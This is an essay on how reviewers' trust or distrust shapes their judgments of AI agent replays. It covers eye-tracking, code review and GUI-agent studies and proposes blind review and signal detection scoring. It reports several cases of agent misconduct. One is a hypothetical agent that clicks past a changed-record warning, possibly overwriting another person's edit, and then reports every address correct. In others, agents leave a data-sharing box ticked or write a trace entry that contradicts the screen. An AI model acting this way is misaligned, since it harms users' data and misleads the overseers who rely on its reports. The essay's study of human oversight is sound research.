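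Researchers could combine these methods to test whether trust changes what people see. They would tell each viewer, at random, that the car had a good or bad track record, show everyone the same ambiguous drives, and ask when the car started braking or how close it came to a cyclist. Ratings of confidence in the car can't replace these questions, because a bad track record justifies lower confidence even if viewers see the same thing.

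### Why trust can soften or sharpen the reaction to an error

A person who trusts a machine may excuse its mistake as bad luck or somebody else's fault. The same person may also react more strongly than a sceptic would, because he expected better.

Suppose one viewer thinks a self-driving car is 90 per cent likely to be reliable, and another thinks it is 40 per cent likely. Both watch it make an obvious mistake that is ten times as likely from an unreliable car as from a reliable one. By Bayes' rule, the trusting viewer's estimate should fall to about 47 per cent and the sceptic's to about 6 per cent. The trusting viewer's estimate falls further, by 43 points against 34, but he still trusts the car far more than the sceptic does. A researcher might therefore conclude that trust makes people harsher if she asked how disappointed they were, or more forgiving if she asked whether they would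 ride in the car again.

How clear the error is should matter too. If it is unclear whether anything went wrong, as with the thermos in the rubbish, a trusting viewer can decide that there was no mistake and avoid disappointment. That is harder to do when the car hits a wall. In the first set of stories in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, people blamed the computer more than the human only after a collision, not after a near miss, which is easier to describe as a success.

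People are also more likely to react strongly when a machine fails at something they think machines do well. That would explain why a computer received more blame for reacting late to a sudden danger and less for failing to foresee a gradual one. A description that raises expectations could therefore lead people to judge a machine more harshly. Both drivers in these stories had impeccable safety records, and readers may have expected more from a computer with such a record than from a person with one. People excuse a failure more easily when someone else could have prevented the accident, as in the stories with two drivers.

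Most of this evidence compares how people judge humans and machines, not how trusting and distrustful people judge machines. The most direct evidence on trust is the near-zero correlation between people's prior trust in self-driving cars and how much they blamed the car. Trusting people should have blamed the car less if they had mainly excused it, and more if they had mainly felt let down. The two reactions may have cancelled out across participants, or the stories may have made what happened so clear that prior trust had little effect on blame.

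## Reviewing the recorded work of an AI agent

A search found no experiment that randomly assigned people to trust or distrust an AI agent and then showed them all the same replay. One may exist, but for now it is unclear whether trusting and distrustful reviewers interpret the same replay differently. According to *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an agent, most research on trust in AI concerns systems that recommend or inform, not systems that act. When an agent sends an email or changes a file, people have to judge whether it should have done so, as well as whether the result is correct.

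The closest evidence comes from four studies of people who check the work of AI agents. None of the studies assigned participants to different levels of trust, and only one, a survey, compared people's judgments by how much trust they had.

### Less trust and stricter standards

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries about how they review proposed code changes. The practitioners answered the same questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. They rated their own trust and did not review any code, replay or trace for the study. Before looking closely at a change, 64.9 per cent said they would trust AI-authored code less than human-authored code, 24.3 per cent would trust both equally, and 10.9 per cent would trust AI-authored code more.

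They also said they would object to AI-authored code on weaker grounds. Asked what they would do if part of a change was probably fine but they had no time to verify it, 19.4 per cent said they would block a human-authored change until someone resolved the doubt, while 43.9 per cent would block an AI-authored one. The share who would approve the change and note the doubt was 19.8 per cent for human-authored code and 5.5 per cent for AI-authored code.

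This extra caution may be sensible. Many practitioners said that AI-authored changes tend to be larger, or that nobody can explain the thinking behind them, so they may have been comparing different kinds of code as well as different authors. People may also not act as they say they would. In one experiment that Rahman and colleagues describe, labelling a code revision as human or AI made no clear difference to whether 385 developers accepted it.

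Trust can also grow with use. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*, and some said they checked less once a system had done well a few times. One became "mindless" after deciding that the system was doing a good job. Another paid attention again only when an AI cited an article that did not exist. If trust mainly makes reviewers skip parts of a replay, they may miss a fault without misreading anything.

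### Watching and reading finished runs

Only one of the four studies showed people a video of an agent at work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 mock websites, each with a "dark pattern", a design that tricks or pressures users. One site had a box already ticked to share the user's data. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised eight others by watching a recording of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. They let the video play if they approved of what Operator was doing and skipped the task if they did not. The researchers did not manipulate viewers' trust in agents or compare viewers by how much they trusted agents.

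Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped people avoid the tricks in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows a higher avoidance rate in ten tasks, no change in four and a lower rate in two. Operator itself may also account for much of the success. In an earlier phase, it avoided 11 of the tricks by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. People supervising it avoided those 11 tricks between 91 and 100 per cent of the time. They avoided the other five between 25 and 82 per cent of the time, though on four of those they still did better than people working alone. Each of these percentages comes from only about 11 people.

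The supervisors were quicker to stop a task than when they worked alone, often at the first thing that surprised them, such as Operator not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This protected them from tricks they hadn't spotted. They said they had not noticed a dark pattern in 66 per cent of cases when supervising and 59 per cent when working alone, so supervising did not make them better at seeing what was wrong. Several looked only at the product Operator had chosen and missed everything else on the page.

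Thirteen of the 22 people said they had to guess why Operator did what it did. One assumed it had picked a product because it was the cheapest. Prior trust could easily affect guesses like this, since someone who trusts an agent will probably guess a more favorable reason than someone who doesn't.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the second and third, people reviewed finished runs by a web-browsing agent, reading its trace and looking at screenshots to decide whether its answer was correct. The researchers did not set how much reviewers trusted the agent here either, or compare reviewers by their trust in it.

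In the second study, participants caught 39 per cent of the wrong answers when a flowchart summarised the agent's process and 65 per cent when a checklist showed what a correct answer needed. The tasks also differed, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. This suggests that reviewers can accept a wrong answer because the process looks sensible, even if they had no strong opinion of the agent beforehand.

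The third study compared an ordinary trace with a new display that linked a checklist to the evidence. Accuracy was 73 per cent with the ordinary trace and 77 per cent with the new display. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each. Accuracy improved because people rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new display. But the new display seems to have made people more confident when they missed a wrong answer. Their confidence in those cases averaged 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary trace.

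### After an agent fails

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues observed 36 programmers working with a coding agent live rather than watching a replay. The researchers did not assign the programmers a level of trust in the agent or measure their trust beforehand. Each programmer had six tasks. In two, the agent wrote correct code; in two, its code visibly failed an automatic check; and in two, its code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but did not do everything the task required.

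The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79 per cent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced what each programmer had checked, which makes it possible to see where the 43 misses came from:

- In 34, the programmer never produced evidence that would have revealed the defect.
- In five, the programmer produced the evidence, such as a wrong test result, but did not realise what it meant.
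- In four, the programmer recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

Most misses therefore happened because people hadn't looked for the right thing, not because they had misinterpreted what they saw. They did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks, but much of it could not have exposed the defect. Reading a replay may be different, since the recording already contains the important moment and the reviewer only has to notice and understand it.

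Smart glasses recorded where the programmers looked, but their eye movements did not reliably predict whether they would find a defect. Those who found one shifted their gaze less often on average, but this difference was no longer clear when the researchers compared the same person's successes and failures. Time was a better predictor, as programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

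One comparison is fairly close to a test of an assigned prior. The researchers varied the task order between programmers, so whether a programmer had just seen the agent fail did not depend on the programmer's own attitude. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A visible failure may make people suspicious for a short time, until the next success reassures them.

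But only six people had a correct task in between, and success rates for different defects ranged from 8 to 75 per cent. Over the whole study, programmers fixed about 39 per cent of silent defects before seeing a visible failure in that round of tasks and 40 per cent afterwards. Even if the short-lived effect is real, it concerns how people check new work, not how they interpret the same recording.

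### One closed warning, two readings

Suppose an agent has to correct 12 delivery addresses in a shop's order system. While it edits the seventh, a box appears with the message "This record has changed since you opened it" and two buttons, "Review" and "Continue". The agent clicks "Continue" in less than a second. Its trace lists the click without a reason, and the agent later reports that all 12 addresses are correct.

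A reviewer who trusts the agent has watched it close hundreds of harmless pop-ups. She assumes that the box was the system's reaction to an edit the agent had just made, and that stopping to read it would have wasted time. Closing a box can be the right thing to do. One of the mock websites that Tang and colleagues built kept interrupting the user with prompts, and the correct response was to resist them.

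A reviewer who distrusts the agent spent last week restoring data it had deleted. He assumes that a colleague was editing the same record and that the agent overwrote the colleague's work to finish sooner. He has some evidence for this kind of suspicion. In tests by Tang and colleagues, two agents running on older AI models noted that a box for sharing the user's data was already ticked, and left it ticked.

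The two reviewers can agree about the message, the button and how quickly the agent clicked, but disagree about whether the agent ignored a warning. She may say it didn't, because she thinks of the box as a routine pop-up. Or they may have seen different things. She might have been watching the address and never read the message, while he paused the replay to read it. A week later, she may remember a pop-up and he may remember a warning about lost data.

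As with the payroll clip, the two reviewers can reasonably disagree, but here they can settle the question by checking the record's history in the order system. If a colleague added a flat number at 10:02 and the agent's edit removed it at 10:03, the distrustful reviewer was right about the damage. If the only earlier change was the agent's own, the trusting reviewer was right.

Even then, they may disagree about the agent. If the history shows that nothing was lost, he can say that the agent was lucky, because it clicked "Continue" without checking. She can reply that it didn't need to check. They can't settle this from the history, because they would first have to agree on what a careful agent should do when it sees such a message.

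### How agent replays differ from police footage

Group loyalty, which matters so much in the police and protest studies, has no close equivalent here. Sommers asked people whether the police shared their values, but it would be odd to ask reviewers that about an agent. Reviewers may still want a particular verdict. A manager who bought the agent may want it to succeed, and an employee who thinks it will replace her may want it to fail. Perhaps most often, reviewers just want to finish. Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they accepted AI output under time pressure, and that pressure could lead even a distrustful reviewer to approve a faulty run.

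Agent replays also usually end with something that a reviewer can check, such as a file, a shopping basket or a program. Viewers of an arrest have no similar way to check whether an officer was fair. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) compared one researcher's labels of agent traces with those of automatic detectors. They agreed on whether the final answer was correct in all 67 traces where they could be compared. They agreed much less on whether the agent had genuinely verified its work, with a kappa of 0.29, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. This was a comparison between a person and software, but two people with different attitudes might well also agree on the result and disagree about the process.

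Checking a result doesn't always settle whether it is right. The silent defects passed an automatic check because it did not test for them. Sometimes people also disagree about what the right answer is. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants asked an agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The price of a daily ticket varied, and the three participants who noticed this wanted to calculate the saving in different ways.

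Finally, replays often come with the agent's own explanation, a trace that describes the screenshots step by step and can mislead people. One participant in the same study believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a basket, although the browser showed only two. The officer's false report in the baton experiments misled people in much the same way, though it was a separate document and the trace runs alongside the screenshots.

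The explanation may also be wrong about why the agent acted. Operator does not normally give its reasons, so Tang and colleagues asked for them after each task in the first phase of their study. They warn that such reasons may be after-the-fact rationalisations. People who identified with the police gave more weight to the officer's report, and people who trust an agent may give more weight to its trace. If so, two reviewers could see the same thing in the screenshots and still disagree because only one of them believes the text.

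### The missing experiment

To test whether trust changes how people read a replay, researchers could show everyone the same 100 replays but randomly vary what each reviewer hears about the agent. Half would hear that an audit had found it very reliable, and half that an audit had found serious problems. A short description might not affect people much, so the researchers could instead show one group ten earlier runs that mostly went well and the other group ten that mostly went badly, as in the experiment with videos of automated cars. They would then ask everyone how much they trusted the agent, to check that the groups differed.

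Because a bad track record is also a good reason to expect more faults, the researchers should tell both groups, truthfully, that 20 of the 100 replays contain a fault. Neither group would then have a good reason to expect more faults than the other, so any difference in how many they report would be harder to justify as a sensible use of background knowledge.

The researchers also need to know which runs are faulty. Experts who don't know what the reviewers heard about the agent could decide this by inspecting the files and records each run left behind. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) notes that planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so real faults would be better. Replays without a clear answer, such as the closed warning, would need a separate set. Nobody could score those as right or wrong, but they would show whether the groups describe an ambiguous event differently.

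For each replay, reviewers would first answer questions about what appeared on the screen, such as what the message said and which button the agent clicked. They would then say whether the agent had understood the message, whether the run contained a fault, and how sure they were. If the groups agreed on the first questions but differed on the later ones, trust would be affecting how they judged the run more than what they noticed or remembered.

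The researchers should also vary how people review the replays. *Counting the Bandages* presents a mathematical model in which a reviewer who overestimates a draft's quality checks it less and misses more errors. The study tested this with an AI reviewer, not with people, but people reviewing replays might do the same. Some reviewers should have to watch every replay in full, while others can skip ahead and open files. If reviewers with different levels of trust in the agent differ only when they can skip, trust probably matters because it changes how much they check. If they also differ when they have to watch everything, they must be attending to or interpreting the same images differently. Hiding the trace from some reviewers would show how much of the difference depends on the agent's explanation.

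The results might not apply to agents that rarely fail. People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Reviewers who find 16 of the 20 faults in 100 replays might find a smaller share if there were only two. The researchers could test this with a second batch of replays with fewer faults.

### Scoring the reviewers

Suppose one reviewer from each group produced these invented results:

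| Reviewer | Faulty runs flagged (of 20) | Sound runs flagged (of 80) | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrustful | 16 | 24 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Trusting | 10 | 4 | 1.64 | 0.82 |

The distrustful reviewer caught six more faults but also flagged 20 more sound runs. A fair score has to count both, because someone who flagged all 100 replays would catch every fault without being able to tell faulty runs from sound ones.

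Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates a reviewer's sensitivity from their threshold. It assumes that each replay makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree, and that faulty runs arouse more suspicion on average than sound ones. It also assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of run, with both curves equally wide. The reviewer flags every run that arouses more suspicion than a certain cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between the centres. It is negative if the reviewer flags runs readily and positive if the reviewer wants more evidence.

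The formulas are:

d′ = z(share of faulty runs flagged) − z(share of sound runs flagged)

c = −½ × [z(share of faulty runs flagged) + z(share of sound runs flagged)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0. The distrustful reviewer flagged 80 per cent of the faulty runs and 30 per cent of the sound ones, which become 0.842 and −0.524. His d′ is 0.842 + 0.524, or about 1.37, and his c is about −0.16. The trusting reviewer flagged 50 and 5 per cent, which become 0 and −1.64, so her d′ is about 1.64 and her c about 0.82.

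By this measure, she is slightly better at telling faulty runs from sound ones, but she needs much more evidence before she will report a fault. If she kept the same sensitivity and adopted his threshold, she would catch about 17 faults and flag about 20 sound runs, which is better than he does on both counts. He catches more faults in the table because he reports them on less evidence.

This doesn't make her the more useful reviewer at her present threshold. He catches one more fault than she does for roughly every three extra false alarms. If a missed fault loses a customer's order and a false alarm takes two minutes to check, the extra faults he catches are well worth the extra false alarms. Accuracy alone would hide this, because she judges 86 of the replays correctly and he judges only 72 correctly, fewer than the 80 that someone who flagged nothing would get right.

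Researchers have collected both kinds of score from people who check AI's work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44 per cent of the errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. These pooled figures give a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72, so the experts generally needed fairly strong evidence before they objected. The study did not vary how much the experts trusted the AI, so it can't show whether distrust would have lowered that threshold.

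The experts answered on a scale of agreement, which is better than a yes or no because it lets researchers see how many errors people would catch at several thresholds. Researchers can then check whether one group really has higher sensitivity or whether the difference depends on the assumption that the two bell curves have the same width.

Two reviewers would not be enough to compare sensitivity. Their d′ scores differ by about 0.3, but with only 20 faulty runs the standard error of that difference is about 0.5, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference in their thresholds is much clearer, at almost 1 with a standard error of about 0.25. If sensitivity also varied within each group, with a standard deviation of 0.5, researchers would need nearly 80 people per group for a four in five chance of detecting a true d′ difference of about 0.3. An experiment with the 12 or 22 participants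 typical of the replay and trace studies could show that distrust makes people flag more runs, but probably not whether it makes them better or worse at finding faults.

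## Ways to reduce the effect, and how well they are tested

Most of the remedies that replay reviewers could use come from courts, forensic laboratories and political psychology, and researchers have tested few of them on video.

| Remedy | Stage it acts on | Material in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Telling viewers where to look | Looking and noticing | Police video |
| Considering the opposite | Interpretation and verdict | Written research reports |
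| Self-affirmation | The wish for a particular answer | Written evidence and political questions |
| Group discussion | Verdict, and what people choose to say | Political questions |
| Professional training | Interpretation and verdict | Legal problems |
| Hiding context | Interpretation and verdict | DNA results |

### Telling viewers where to look

In the eye-tracking studies, the viewers who watched the officer most also disagreed most about him, so telling everyone to watch him is unlikely to help. Spreading attention more evenly might work better. *The eyes have it* (2024), a study comparing what police officers look at with what their body cameras record, reports that in 2017 Sternisko and colleagues reduced bias in viewers' legal judgments by telling them to give the officer and the civilian equal consideration and attention. Asking for equal consideration may account for some of the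 reduction, since it tells viewers to be fair as well as to look at both people.

Changing where people look can also shift everyone's opinion without removing the influence of their attitudes. *Bias in video evidence* (Kalle and Hammock, 2019) compared people who focused on the citizen in a filmed police encounter, on the officer, or on both. Those who focused on the citizen judged him more harshly and the officer more kindly than the other two groups did. But viewers' implicit racial attitudes predicted their judgments of both men on every measure.

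The camera also directs viewers' attention, since a body camera mostly shows the civilian and not the officer wearing it. In eight experiments, Turner, Caruso and colleagues (*Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent*, 2019) found that viewers judged officers' actions as less intentional when they saw body camera footage instead of dashboard footage. Jones, Crozier and Strange (*Look there!*, 2019) found similar leniency when they compared body camera footage with surveillance footage of one encounter. When they compared it with bystander footage, they found the effect in only one of four encounters.

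One possible remedy is to show viewers more than one angle. *The eyes have it* reports that adding a third-person view reduced the bias in some circumstances. Korva, a researcher at the University of Ottawa, showed 330 people a simulated use of force from a body camera, a bystander's camera, a security camera or all three. The angle did not generally affect their judgments, so there may have been little camera bias to remove.

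Viewers could also think about what the camera missed. Granot, Balcetis and colleagues, in *In the Eyes of the Law*, argue that people assume their interpretation of a video is more complete than it is. Granot and Igliozzi (2023), in *Psychological perspectives on the presentation of video evidence*, therefore asked viewers to consider what information was missing from a scene. Their pilot data suggest that this might narrow the gap between people who watch body camera and dashboard footage of the same event. That gap comes from the camera, so the instruction might not reduce disagreement between people who watch the same recording with different attitudes to the police.

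For replays, an equivalent instruction would be to read every message and look at the whole screen, not just at what the agent is clicking. Several people who supervised Operator looked only at the product it had chosen, so this could plausibly help them notice more. They would still not know from this whether the agent had a good reason for its choice.

### Imagining the opposite result

Telling people to be objective seems to do little. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston repeated an earlier experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same two studies on deterrence. They asked some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to consider at each step whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The request for objectivity barely helped, but imagining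 the opposite result largely removed the bias.

One reason may be the bias blind spot that Jones and colleagues described, since people who think they are objective see nothing to correct. Imagining the opposite result gives people a specific task, however fair they think they are.

A juror watching the protest video could imagine the same crowd carrying signs for the other side and ask whether she would still say they had blocked the door. A reviewer who trusts an agent could imagine an unreliable agent making the same click. However, researchers don't seem to have tested this method on disputed footage, which is harder to re-examine than a written report.

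The exercise also works only for questions on which the agent's identity should make no difference. It can help a reviewer decide whether a click broke the rules. But when estimating how likely the run is to contain a hidden fault, the reviewer has good reason to treat reliable and unreliable agents differently.

### Self-affirmation

Self-affirmation is meant to reduce motivated reasoning. People write about a value that matters to them, such as friendship, before they see evidence that challenges their views. The idea is that people who feel secure about themselves have less need to defend an opinion. In *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (2000), Cohen, Aronson and Steele found that people who had done this exercise responded with less bias to written evidence against their view of capital punishment.

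Later results were less encouraging. *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (2022), by Lyons, Farhart and colleagues, brought together studies by several research teams that tried different versions of the exercise and consistently found little effect on political attitudes, factual beliefs or evaluations of news sources. The studies did not test disputed video, but there is no strong reason to expect better results there. The exercise is even less promising when people review agents, because a reviewer who simply expects an agent to fail is not defending a threatened loyalty.

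### Discussion can narrow or widen a gap

Jurors discuss a video before they reach a verdict, and studies of political discussion suggest that the effect of discussion depends heavily on who is in the group. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had 63 people in Colorado discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, met in separate groups. Afterwards, members of each group agreed more with one another, but the two cities' views were further apart.

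Fishkin, Siu and colleagues found the opposite in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021). They brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five national issues in politically mixed groups. Compared with a control group, the participants moved closer together on policy and felt less hostile towards the other party. The groups also had moderators and balanced briefing materials, so the mix of people may not fully explain these changes.

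Neither experiment used video, and opinions about policy differ from reports of what happened on a screen. A group watching a replay has the advantage of being able to rewind to the disputed moment. But if everyone already trusts the agent, they may just give one another reasons to approve its work. Reviewers should therefore write down what they saw before they discuss it.

### Whether professional training helps

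Training might teach people to set their loyalties aside. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, tested this with 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. In a Cultural Cognition Project post, *They saw a statutory ambiguity*, Kahan presented the study as a sequel to the protest experiment, but its participants worked on two written legal problems and watched no video.

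In one problem, the defendants had left 400 large, reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve, and participants had to decide whether the containers counted as junk or debris under a law against littering. Half read that the defendants were aid workers leaving water for people crossing the border illegally, and the other half read that they were construction workers who were building a border fence and meant to drink the water themselves. Kahan and his co-authors thought this difference had no bearing on the legal question. The table shows what percentage of each group among the public found a violation.

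| Worldview | Aid workers | Fence builders |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 77 | 41 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 52 | 74 |

The other problem concerned a police officer who leaked confidential information to a family-planning centre and said he had not known this was illegal. Depending on the version, the centre provided information about abortion services or counselled women on alternatives to abortion. The public again divided along cultural lines, though less sharply.

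The researchers then used regression models to estimate how much more likely people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their values. The figures below are averages for the two problems.

| Participants | Effect, in percentage points | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | 16 to 28 |
| Law students | 12 | −2 to 26 |
| Lawyers | 2 | −12 to 16 |
| Judges | −5 | −17 to 7 |

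Judges were clearly less partisan than the public on these problems, but they may have had a small bias. Kahan and colleagues calculated that the judges' answers were 20 times more consistent with no bias than with a bias of 10 points, but only 2.7 times more consistent with no bias than with one of 5 points.

The same judges were divided along cultural lines over risks such as global warming and the legalisation of marijuana. Kahan and his co-authors concluded that legal training teaches people to recognise which features of a legal problem matter, and that this keeps them impartial only when they are doing legal work.

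That explanation fits the results, but people were not randomly assigned to become judges, and judges differ from the public in many ways besides training. The leak problem may also have been too easy to reveal much partisanship among lawyers. Between 82 and 95 per cent of the lawyers in the opposed cultural groups found a violation in either version, leaving little room for a gap between the groups. Kahan and his co-authors could reply that training produces this consensus. Even so, judges might divide more when the law is less clear.

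Judges also respond to what other people draw to their attention. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich report in *Altering Attention in Adjudication* that judges gave shorter sentences when they had information about the cost of prison. This suggests that a lawyer could also influence judges by telling them what to notice in a video. The finding is not evidence of partisanship, and a judge might reasonably consider the cost of prison.

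It is unclear whether legal expertise protects people from the influence of prior attitudes when they judge video, because the task can mix partly legal questions, such as whether a crowd "obstructed" an entrance, with plain observation, such as whether a man stood in the doorway. Similarly, a reviewer who has spent years looking for irregularities in order records might judge an agent's edits to those records well but have no such protection when judging the tone of its emails.

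### Recording the evidence before learning the context

Forensic scientists have a more direct way to limit outside influence. A fingerprint examiner who knows that a suspect has confessed may be more likely to see a match in a smudged print. Seeing the suspect's clear print too early can also mislead her, because she may then find its features in the smudge.

Linear sequential unmasking, which Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed in 2015, controls the order in which a forensic examiner receives information. An examiner comparing fingerprints studies the print from the crime scene and records its features before she sees the suspect's. She may then revise her notes within limits, but must record any changes. Information irrelevant to the comparison, such as a confession, is kept from her.

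Direct tests of the whole sequence are scarce, but researchers have tested hiding context from analysts. In *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2011), Dror and Hampikian used DNA results from a real gang-rape case. The original analysts had concluded that they could not exclude one suspect as a source of the DNA. They knew that another man had testified against him as part of a plea deal. Dror and Hampikian gave the same results to 17 analysts who did not know about the testimony. Only one agreed with the original conclusion, while 12 excluded the suspect and four found the evidence inconclusive.

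The original analysts may have differed from the 17 in other ways, so the testimony may not explain all of the difference between their conclusions. The 17 also disagreed among themselves, even though they had no context to bias them. Hiding information can remove one source of disagreement, but people may still disagree when the evidence is ambiguous.

The baton experiments by Jones and colleagues are the closest test with video. Withholding the officer's false report worked well, but delaying it did not help, because it misled people about equally whether they read it before or after the footage.

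However, nobody asked these viewers what was in the man's hands until after they had read the report, which mentioned a knife. Researchers could test whether writing down an earlier answer helps by having one group answer the questions both before and after reading the report. Even if the final answers were no better, the earlier ones would show what each person had seen before reading it.

According to Scientific American's *Video evidence and eyewitness accounts*, the memory researcher Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues argued in 2016 that police officers should likewise write their account before watching footage. Watching first may strengthen their memory of what the video shows and weaken their memory of everything else. But Anderson et al. note that some officers want to watch first because they fear that inconsistencies will damage their credibility. A reviewer may have the same fear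 if his manager will compare his early notes with the final facts. He will write more honest notes if he knows that nobody will penalise him for changing his mind.

### How to review a replay blind

The proposed procedure below applies the same idea to replays, but no study seems to have tested it. It uses the earlier example of an agent that corrected 12 addresses and clicked "Continue" on a message about a changed record.

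1. Before anyone watches, the team writes down what the agent had to do and what will count as a fault. For this job, the list might include overwriting somebody else's edit and dismissing a message about changed data without opening it.
2. Somebody who won't review the run removes the agent's name, its track record, its trace and its final report. The reviewer keeps the original instructions, since without them he can't tell a right action from a wrong one.
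3. The reviewer watches the whole replay and logs what happens and when, leaving out motives. He writes "04:12, box says the record has changed; agent clicks Continue", not "agent ignores warning".
4. He gives a provisional verdict and says how sure he is. For any ambiguous moment, he also estimates how many times more likely it would be in a faulty run than in a sound one. He then locks these notes so that nobody can alter them.
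5. He receives the missing information one piece at a time, starting with the order system's history, then the trace, and finally the agent's name and track record. After each piece, he writes down whether he has changed his mind and why.
6. He gives a final verdict, and the team keeps it beside the provisional one.

The two reviewers in the earlier example disagreed about whether a careful agent would have opened the message, which the order history can't settle. If the team writes the criteria for this before watching, neither reviewer can choose a standard that suits their opinion of the agent.

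The times matter because other people need to find the same moment. Sabatino (2026), writing about video in appeal courts, warns that the on-screen counter may not show the actual time, and that lawyers' briefs may not point to the critical parts of a recording. Replay reviewers can avoid some of these problems by matching the video to the computer's record of clicks and edits. They can't copy a standard procedure from the courts. University of Colorado Boulder researchers report that US courts lack unified guidance on video evidence, although about 80 per cent of criminal cases included it as of 2016.

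Even with the agent's name hidden, a regular reviewer may recognise the agent from the way it works. The procedure also doesn't conceal that an AI agent did the job, so somebody who distrusts all agents will still bring that distrust to the replay. Hiding the name should help most when reviewers have different opinions of particular agents and can't easily tell those agents apart.

### What hiding a track record costs

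Reviewers who can't see an agent's track record may lose useful evidence. Suppose a firm uses two agents equally often. One makes a fault in 1 per cent of its runs and the other in 20 per cent. A reviewer sees an ambiguous moment that is five times as likely in a faulty run as in a sound one.

A viewer who knows which agent he is watching should put the chance of a fault at about 5 per cent for the better agent and 56 per cent for the worse one. If he doesn't know, he has to start from the average rate of 10.5 per cent and ends up at about 37 per cent for both. A firm that inspects the files whenever the chance exceeds 20 per cent would then inspect the better agent's runs too, and find nothing wrong in about 19 out of 20 of them.

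Revealing the track record at the end avoids most of this drawback, because the reviewer can still combine it with his estimate of how strongly the clip indicates a fault. Since he made that estimate without knowing the record, he is also less likely to count the record twice.

But the reviewer can't recover what he missed because he didn't know what to look for. If one agent often overwrites other people's edits, an informed reviewer would watch for that. The firm could add known types of fault to the criteria for every agent, without saying which agent tends to make them. A manager could also use the track records to choose which runs need review, without telling the reviewer anything about the choice.

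### Two reviewers with opposed attitudes

A firm could give each replay to one reviewer who trusts the agent and one who doesn't, instead of hiding the agent's identity. The reviewers would have to work separately, since otherwise one might adopt the other's opinion.

In the earlier invented example, the distrustful reviewer flagged 16 of the 20 faulty runs and 24 of the 80 sound ones, while the trusting reviewer flagged 10 faulty runs and 4 sound ones. If their mistakes were independent, their verdicts would combine as follows, on average.

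| Verdicts | Faulty runs | Sound runs | Chance that the run is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag it | 8 | 1.2 | 87% |
| Only the distrustful reviewer flags it | 8 | 22.8 | 26% |
| Only the trusting reviewer flags it | 2 | 2.8 | 42% |
| Neither flags it | 2 | 53.2 | 4% |

When these reviewers agree, their verdict is strong evidence, because one of them has gone against their usual leaning. When they disagree, the chance of a fault is 28 per cent overall, not far above the firm's initial 20 per cent. Somebody should then check the files, because the disagreement doesn't show which reviewer is right.

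Two trusting reviewers offer much less protection if they make the same mistakes. Suppose both miss the same 10 faults and raise the same four false alarms. They will agree on every run, and 12 per cent of the runs they approve will be faulty, the same as with one reviewer. If their mistakes were independent, about 6 per cent would be faulty. Reviewers who learned about an agent from the same colleague, or saw the same earlier failure, may make many of the same mistakes.

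The logs can also help explain a disagreement. If only the distrustful reviewer wrote down the message at 04:12, the trusting one can go back and read it. If both wrote it down, they don't need to rewatch the clip and should return to the criteria they agreed on before the replay.
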